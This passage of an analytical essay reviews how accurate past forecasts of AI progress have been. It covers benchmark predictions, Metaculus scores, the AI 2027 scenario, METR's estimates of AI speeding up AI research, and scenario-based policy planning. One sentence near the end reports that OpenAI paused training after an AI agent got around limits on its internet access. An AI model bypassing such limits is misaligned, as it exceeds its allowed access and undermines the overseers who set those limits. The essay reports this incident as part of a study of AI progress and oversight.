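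Later forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, even after seeing how wrong the earlier ones were. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel, LEAP, about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hardest problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

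One reader pointed out that the hard set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than they had together. Luck matters a lot with so few problems. A model that could solve only 14% of such problems would get at least five out of 15 about one time in twenty, and companies test many models, which makes a lucky score more likely. Even so, the forecast for 2026 was too low, because the question is about the best score, which later results can't lower.

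Members of the LEAP panel disagreed, and a quarter of its superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. If they turn out to be right, the Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check what else they predicted, which would be impossible with a survey that published only a single median.

### Individuals, crowds and simple rules

The superforecasters did poorly at forecasting AI benchmark results, but they were no less accurate than the experts across all the tournament's resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

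Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public to whom the institute gave the same questions. The public sample's average accuracy would have placed it at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. So even if the forecasts of experts and superforecasters are flawed, they are not random guesses, and a poll of the general public would be a poor substitute for them.

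The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it also beat predicting no change, which individuals had not done. It didn't beat trend extrapolation, which is disappointing for a group of skilled people, though only some of the questions were about AI.

Combining forecasts couldn't rescue the ones about benchmarks, because in 2022 nearly everyone expected language models to improve too slowly.

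Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from thousands of volunteers, has a longer record on AI. Its staff examined 64 resolved yes-or-no questions and found that the volunteers' combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. A second version, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%, scored 0.182. The score was 0.237 in an earlier analysis of fewer of these questions, where the site's performance was described as "near chance".

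Whether 0.207 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 71% every time should expect a score of 0.71 × 0.29, or about 0.206. The volunteers did about as well as someone who could usually tell which answer was more likely but was never very sure of it. The staff also ran a simulation that assumed the volunteers' probabilities were exactly right, and bad luck alone produced a score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a fair reply to the claim that the site does no better than chance, but it also shows that 64 questions are too few to establish much.

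The volunteers did better on 88 questions about quantities and dates. Metaculus scores these with a measure similar to a Brier score averaged over every possible cut-off, such as "before 2024" and "before 2025". The volunteers scored 0.096, while treating every value in the permitted range as equally likely would have scored 0.172.

That comparison is generous to the volunteers, because hardly anyone would forecast that way. The more useful comparison would be with trend extrapolation. The questions also covered company funding, new laws and the popularity of research topics as well as what AI can do. Someone could do well on them by knowing how slowly legislatures work. The staff acknowledge that a good overall record doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question. (They were also grading their own site, and when a reader asked for the data and the code, they offered to share the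 code privately or tidy it up first.)

### Forecasts that expected too much

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. Most of the forecasts above about written tests underestimated progress, but some people have overestimated it.

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In the scenario, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. The group later compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. It has since raised this figure to a preliminary 75%. Developments that the scenario fits into two years would take about three years at 65% of the predicted pace, or about two years and eight months at 75%.

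Unlike most earlier long-range forecasters, the group checked its predictions, and it concluded that they had been too dramatic. But it graded itself, and its single percentage combines measures as different as benchmark scores and company revenue. The percentage is also little evidence of whether the later part of the scenario will happen. In that part, AI speeds up its own development, so misjudging the strength of that effect would matter far more than misjudging progress in 2025.

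Over the same year, AI progressed faster than LEAP's median expert predicted and slower than *AI 2027* predicted. Forecasters who expect slow progress and those who expect explosive progress have therefore both been wrong recently. Readers can't correct for this by always moving dates earlier, because the right correction depends on who made the forecast.

### Benchmarks, physical tasks and economic effects

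The errors look more regular when grouped by what people were predicting. Forecasters nearly always underestimated progress on benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Mathematics produced the largest errors in the 2016 survey, Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament.

Part of the reason may be that scores rise unevenly. A model that can solve only the easiest few per cent of a set of problems often improves slowly at first, then quickly once it can handle problems of average difficulty. A forecaster who extrapolates the recent slow rise from a score of 7% will miss the faster rise that follows.

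Some of the improvement may also not be real. Sarma and colleagues describe evidence that models have seen benchmark questions during training, so a high score can come partly from memory. In one experiment, researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions, and GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time. The forecasters were still wrong about the scores, which they had been asked to predict, but they may have been less wrong about what AI could do. Memorised questions don't explain the result at the Mathematical Olympiad, whose organisers write new problems every year. Both groups in the tournament gave that outcome the lowest probability.

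There is much less evidence about forecasts for physical tasks, and unlike the rest, it mostly shows progress coming later than expected. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about early 2022, and Levermore judged a year later that none could. Company executives' forecasts for driverless cars were also too early. The researchers gave later dates for other robot milestones, such as assembling any LEGO set, so those could not yet have been late by 2023. One missed date for laundry is not enough to show that AI researchers are generally too optimistic about robots.

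The three missed games are also weaker evidence than they seem. The survey asked what a leading laboratory could do if it tried, but Levermore could only check what laboratories had done and announced. After about 2019, the largest companies moved most of their effort from games to language. Perhaps one of them could have built an unbeatable Angry Birds player by 2020 but had no reason to. Any forecast about feasibility has this problem, which makes experts look more optimistic than they were.

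Forecasts of AI's economic effects are the hardest to judge because so few have reached their target dates. In an early example cited by Armstrong and Sotala, J. Storrs Hall predicted in 2011 that AI would be replacing scientists and other professionals within a decade, but this plainly hadn't happened by 2021.

In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers working on their own software projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools. It asked economists and machine-learning researchers to predict the result, and both groups expected AI to cut the time per task by nearly 40%. Sarma and colleagues report that the programmers took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

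The study covered only sixteen people working on software they already knew well, so its result may not hold across the economy, and the tools they used are now out of date. But the experts were forecasting the effect of those same tools, so later progress doesn't make their forecasts more accurate. They had probably seen impressive scores on programming benchmarks and assumed that the benefits would carry over to real work. At about the same time, other experts were underestimating how fast those scores would rise. The same person could make both mistakes, underestimating the next model's test scores while overestimating how much the current model helps at work.

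LEAP now includes questions directly about economic effects. Its median expert expects people with at most a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2026, roughly the current share. The panel also gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. Because the hiring forecast covers 2026, it will be one of the first of these forecasts that can be scored.

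## What short-range accuracy says about AI timelines

Experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on written tests. This implies that transformative AI will arrive sooner than they forecast only if the underestimates reflect more than one mistake, experts who underestimate progress over two years also underestimate it over twenty, and AI's economic effects keep pace with its test scores. Each of these conditions is less well established than the underestimates themselves.

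### How many mistakes the experts made

Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI on all four benchmark questions. This would happen one time in sixteen if the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, but they were not independent, because the rapid improvement of language models caused all four.

Statisticians have a formula for how much evidence is left in such a case. Say the error on each of *n* questions has variance σ², and the errors on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The average of the *n* errors then has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, while the average of *m* independent errors has variance σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

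*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

so *n* related questions are worth *m* independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, the tournament's four questions are worth 4/3.1, or about 1.3. The 0.7 is an assumption, since four questions are too few to measure it.

| Number of questions | Worth, if *r* is 0.1 | If *r* is 0.3 | If *r* is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |

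Adding more benchmarks of the same kind hardly helps, because the whole set can never count for more than 1/*r* independent benchmarks. Forecasts from different years help more. Experts underestimated AI's progress in mathematics in forecasts made in 2016, 2021 and 2022, and in programming in forecasts made in 2025, even though the later forecasters had a chance to learn from the earlier errors. Together, these errors are stronger evidence than the tournament alone. But they all concern the same run of progress in language models, so they probably amount to only two or three separate mistakes.

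Long-range forecasts are also likely to share errors. Dillon, who studied two forecasting websites for Rethink Priorities in 2021, expected this because the same economic, technological and political changes affect all of them. The pandemic, for example, would have upset many predictions made in 2015 on different subjects. Similarly, a war that stopped chip production would delay almost every AI milestone in a survey.

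### From two years ahead to twenty

The Forecasting Research Institute used its 2022 tournament to test whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Participants' track records therefore gave no clear reason to believe one side over the other.

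This doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless at long range. Nobody knows yet whose views about 2100 are right, so the institute could compare short-range accuracy only with long-range opinions. The best short-range forecasters could still be closer to the truth, for instance if the truth lies in the middle and fewer of them hold extreme views. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, which would hide a weak relationship. The long-range questions were about risks, not about when AI will reach a given level. When the next batch of questions resolves in 2030, the institute can check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have distinctive long-range views.

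Dillon compared the accuracy of near and distant forecasts directly, using 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record forecasts on any subject. The longer-range predictions were more accurate.

| Horizon | Predictions | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
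| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

The fourth column gives the average score that the same probabilities would earn if they were exactly right. It falls when people give probabilities nearer to 0 or 100%, and here it falls almost as much as the actual score does. The last column, the part of the score due to imperfect probabilities, hardly changes. So the hobbyists were more confident about their distant questions, and justifiably, because those questions were easier.

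An invented example shows how easy questions can produce this result.

| Question | Early forecast | Brier score | Late forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the home team win on Saturday? (It does.) | 50%, a month before | 0.25 | 55%, a day before | 0.20 |
| Will Switzerland join the European Union within ten years? (It doesn't.) | 10%, ten years before | 0.01 | 2%, one year before | 0.0004 |

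Both forecasts about Switzerland were more accurate than both forecasts about football, even though the forecaster made the Switzerland forecasts much further in advance. But on each question, the later forecast was better. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and Dillon thought it was a very plausible explanation of the PredictionBook scores.

In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav separated the two effects using about 45,000 predictions from PredictionBook and a similar number from Metaculus. Across all predictions, horizon and Brier score were almost uncorrelated (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). When niplav compared only forecasts on the same question, later forecasts were generally more accurate on both sites. That comparison is the relevant one for AI timelines because the difficulty of the question stays the same.

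We can't tell from short-range accuracy how quickly accuracy fades at longer ranges. niplav tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing, and got answers from less than a day to about 10²¹ years, depending on the forecasting site, the comparison and the type of curve. The data only cover forecasts up to about ten years ahead. Beyond that, there is little evidence besides Tetlock's small study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead.

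Dillon also found a forecasting error that would make AI timelines too early. On both websites, events happened less often than forecasters predicted, and the gap grew with the horizon. Most PredictionBook questions were about whether a particular event would happen, and Dillon suspected that people are reluctant to give a plausible event a low probability when it has years to occur. For horizons above five years, the best simple correction was to multiply the probability by 0.86 and subtract 11 percentage points. This would reduce a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 to 32%, which would push the 50% date later.

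That correction isn't suitable for AI surveys as it stands. Dillon offered it with "a pinch of salt", it cannot produce a probability above 75%, and it is based on hobbyists' predictions on many different subjects. But it draws on far more forecasts than the benchmark errors do, and it suggests an error in the opposite direction.

### From test scores to work and the economy

Even if experts underestimate test scores however far ahead they forecast, a forecast of transformative AI depends on more than test scores. METR measures progress by the length of the tasks an AI can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. People who extrapolate METR's chart expect that AI will quite soon handle tasks that would take a person months or years.

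In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that these extrapolations are badly misleading. He compared them with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI, and found that AI succeeds only at much shorter tasks in real work. From June to October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. Naam blames the way people build benchmarks, which require tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong and so exclude a lot of ordinary work. However, four months is a short period, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

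The economy has changed less than test scores or the way AI researchers work. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of Danish workers that found hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024. They also describe an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, where consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work than colleagues without it on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but firms need years to reorganise around a new tool.

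Those studies used models that are now old, and a slow start is normal even for technologies that later have large effects. Electricity took decades to measurably raise productivity. The small effects so far are therefore weak evidence that AI won't transform the economy, but they show that test scores can rise much faster than the economy changes.

One way to deal with this is to forecast the stages separately, as the Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* does. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. It then estimates how long it will take before AI actually does half of those jobs, with a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. For comparison, the writer says personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable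 in most jobs to being used in them.

Past errors in forecasting benchmark results are a reason to reconsider his first set of numbers, but they provide almost no evidence about the second, which depends on regulation, how firms adopt new tools, and whether an advanced AI could do much of the work of installing itself.

### The newest forecasts

The most alarming recent forecasts rely on a different measurement, the speed of AI research. If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, progress could accelerate sharply. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

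In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The test scores of Anthropic's models, including three that the public had not seen, rose about twice as fast from around October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that percentage from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

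The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the group's forecasters say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They consider this milestone reached when a leading company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had put only a 50% chance on this happening before 2029. The forecasters also now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

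The group reached its dates in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Continue Anthropic's figures on how much research its AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Continue the growth in how much each gain in test scores speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
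| Tom Davidson's simple model, if better software alone can keep progress accelerating | 2027 |
| The group's own model, keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The six methods agree quite well, but they draw on closely related measurements, several of them from Anthropic. If the methods' errors had a correlation of 0.7, again an assumed figure, the six together would provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent methods.

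Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimate implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

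Forecasters again underestimated AI, here on something closer to HLMI than an exam score is. But METR's range starts at 1.3, and if the true speed-up is near that end, Greenblatt's forecast was about right. The estimate also covers only one company. OpenAI published richer data on its own models the same month, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure.

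Zvi takes the METR report seriously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

Metaculus had later dates in July 2026, with forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first question requires a single program to pass a set of tests, most of them written. The second also requires physical skill, such as assembling a complicated model car from instructions. Neither requires AI to have changed the economy. These forecasts came before METR's report, so the volunteer forecasters may have changed their dates since. Unlike the AI Futures dates, the Metaculus forecasts also allow for the possibility that people deliberately slow AI down, which may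 explain some of the difference.

### Forecasts that keep moving the same way

When forecasters give an earlier date each time they are asked, they may be reacting too slowly to new information. Probability theory gives a way to test this.

Suppose Jana gives HLMI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 and thinks next year's news is equally likely to raise her probability to 50% or lower it to 30%. The average of those two is 40%, the same as her probability today. If she thought an increase had an 80% chance, the average would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%, and she should already say 46% today. A rational forecaster can expect her probability to change, but today's probability always equals the average of those she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

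The 50% date in AI Impacts' surveys has moved from 2061 to 2060, then to 2047 and 2042. If each revision was equally likely to go either way, all three would be towards earlier dates one time in eight. But the date should drift slightly later in years when HLMI doesn't arrive, because each such year rules out some of the early dates. Under Laplace's rule, for example, the 50% date moves two years later for every year of failure. So the survey respondents seem to update too slowly.

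But three revisions are very few, and the first was only a year, no larger than the correction AI Impacts later made to the 2022 date. The test also applies to one person's beliefs over time, whereas each survey had new respondents. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and it could have surprised even perfectly rational forecasters into moving their dates by many years. And the date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later before it moved earlier.

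The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts more often, and not always in the same direction. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for a closely related milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update made the group's timelines slightly shorter, and the November update made them much shorter. Zvi thinks many of the people who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months.

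Metaculus's volunteer forecasters moved their date the other way. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 the volunteers expected AGI in about five years, down from about fifty, even for definitions that include robotics. That would put the date around 2030. By July 2026, the forecast for the definition with robotics was October 2032. Some of this difference may come from rounding, and some from more than a year passing without AGI. Still, the volunteers saw much the same news as the survey respondents and the AI Futures Project and didn't move their date earlier, so it would have been wrong to expect their next revision to be earlier.

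### What a correction would look like

A reader who still wants to use an expert date could widen it into a range. In the latest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, the 50% date for HLMI was 18 years away. If she thinks forecasts like this can be wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction, her range is 6 to 54 years, or 2030 to 2078.

The 18 comes from the survey, but the factor of three is an assumption. No study has measured how wrong long-range AI forecasts tend to be, because the target dates of too few have passed. A factor of three isn't absurd, since AI researchers in 2016 overestimated the wait for top scores in the Putnam competition by a factor of nearly four, while Sergey Brin underestimated the wait for driverless taxis by a factor of about 1.6.

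| Assumed largest error | Years from December 2024 | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 9 to 36 | 2033 to 2060 |
| Factor of 3 | 6 to 54 | 2030 to 2078 |
| Factor of 5 | 3.6 to 90 | 2028 to 2114 |

Turning a range into probabilities requires a further assumption about how forecast errors are distributed. If 80% of errors fall within a factor of three, and errors are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, HLMI has about a 25% chance of arriving within ten years and a 12% chance of taking more than fifty.

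This correction suits someone who has seen only the headline date. The average curve behind that date is already very wide, so widening it by another factor of three would count some of the uncertainty twice.

The correction also leaves the middle of the range at 18 years. A reader who gives more weight to the benchmark errors could move it to 12, which would change the range to 4 to 36 years. A reader who gives more weight to Dillon's finding that events happen less often than people predict would move it later. Choosing between them means judging which record more closely resembles HLMI, and neither contains an event much like it.

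### Dates that people can change

Unlike a weather forecast, an AI forecast can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may discourage investment and slow it down. Their example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry based its planning on it, and companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

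Publishing a forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues published theirs partly to persuade companies and governments to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. If they succeed, there may be no superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and their forecast will be impossible to score because its condition will not have been met. The 1976 fusion plan couldn't be scored either, because the funding it depended on didn't come.

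Companies have already shown that they can slow down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September it stopped more of its work after an AI agent got around limits on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A pause of a few weeks makes no difference to a forecast for 2042, but it could matter for a forecast of whether something happens before the end of 2027. A pause of several years under an international agreement would matter for nearly all forecasts.

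The people with the best information about AI progress also have a stake in what they report. A company raising money benefits if investors believe its AI is improving quickly, but sometimes it has reasons to report slower progress. Anthropic has promised to take strict security measures by the time its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report and thought the models probably had.

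Outside checks on AI companies are still weak. Mother Jones reports that METR takes no money from the companies but depends on Anthropic for access, and that Anthropic offered a job to a co-author of METR's report during the investigation. The co-author declined, and METR's new rules would require someone in that position to step aside. Benchmarks have similar problems. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. Meta once entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking and released a different one. Forecasts that extrapolate from such scores may therefore reflect what companies chose to show.

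### Scenarios or probabilities

Given these problems, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to stop arguing about exactly when AGI will arrive and instead use forecasts to build scenarios, as military planners do. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 11 September 2001 because either would be so serious, even if they think it unlikely. Similarly, a government could ask what it would need if AGI arrived in 2029, in 2040 or after 2050, and start with whatever helps in all three cases, such as training officials to evaluate AI systems.

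They would tie other policies to events instead of dates. Security measures should respond to what AI can demonstrably do, since a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before it goes on sale. Support for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, provided the government has set up the programmes in advance. Among the signs that should make planners reconsider a long timeline, the researchers list AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks by itself, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. (They are less keen on such triggers later in the same report, where they warn against committing to a response in advance, because AI has passed many impressive thresholds without much change in policy.)

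This is sensible advice for decisions that would be the same on any timeline, but planners still need probabilities because they can't prepare for everything. Sarma and colleagues want them to choose scenarios that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging", and calling a scenario plausible is a judgment about its probability. They also accept that preparing too early has drawbacks, including regulation that protects large companies from smaller rivals and government spending that could have gone to present problems.

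Suppose a programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if transformative AI arrives before 2032, but would be useless otherwise. It is worth funding if the chance of arrival before 2032 is above 5%. An official who puts that chance at 10% and one who puts it at 40% can agree to fund the programme despite their different timelines, while one who puts it at 1% should refuse. A rough probability is enough for this decision, but without one the three officials could not tell that they disagree about the facts rather than about what is worth protecting.

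Scenarios can also distort judgement, as they did when Tetlock asked his experts about Canada. A ministry that spends a year working through a vivid scenario for 2027 may come to believe it too readily. Writing down a probability before and after the exercise would at least show whether this had happened, and would leave a record that others could score or put through the revision test.

Sarma and colleagues want more forecasts conditional on policy, such as how much government limits on computing power would delay AGI. These would be more useful than a single date, but they are harder to make well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems built for forecasting now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional ones. Even a good conditional forecast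 can mislead readers about a policy's effect. Governments are more likely to restrict computing power if AGI looks close, so a well-calibrated forecaster might give an earlier date for AGI with restrictions than without them, even though the restrictions would delay it.
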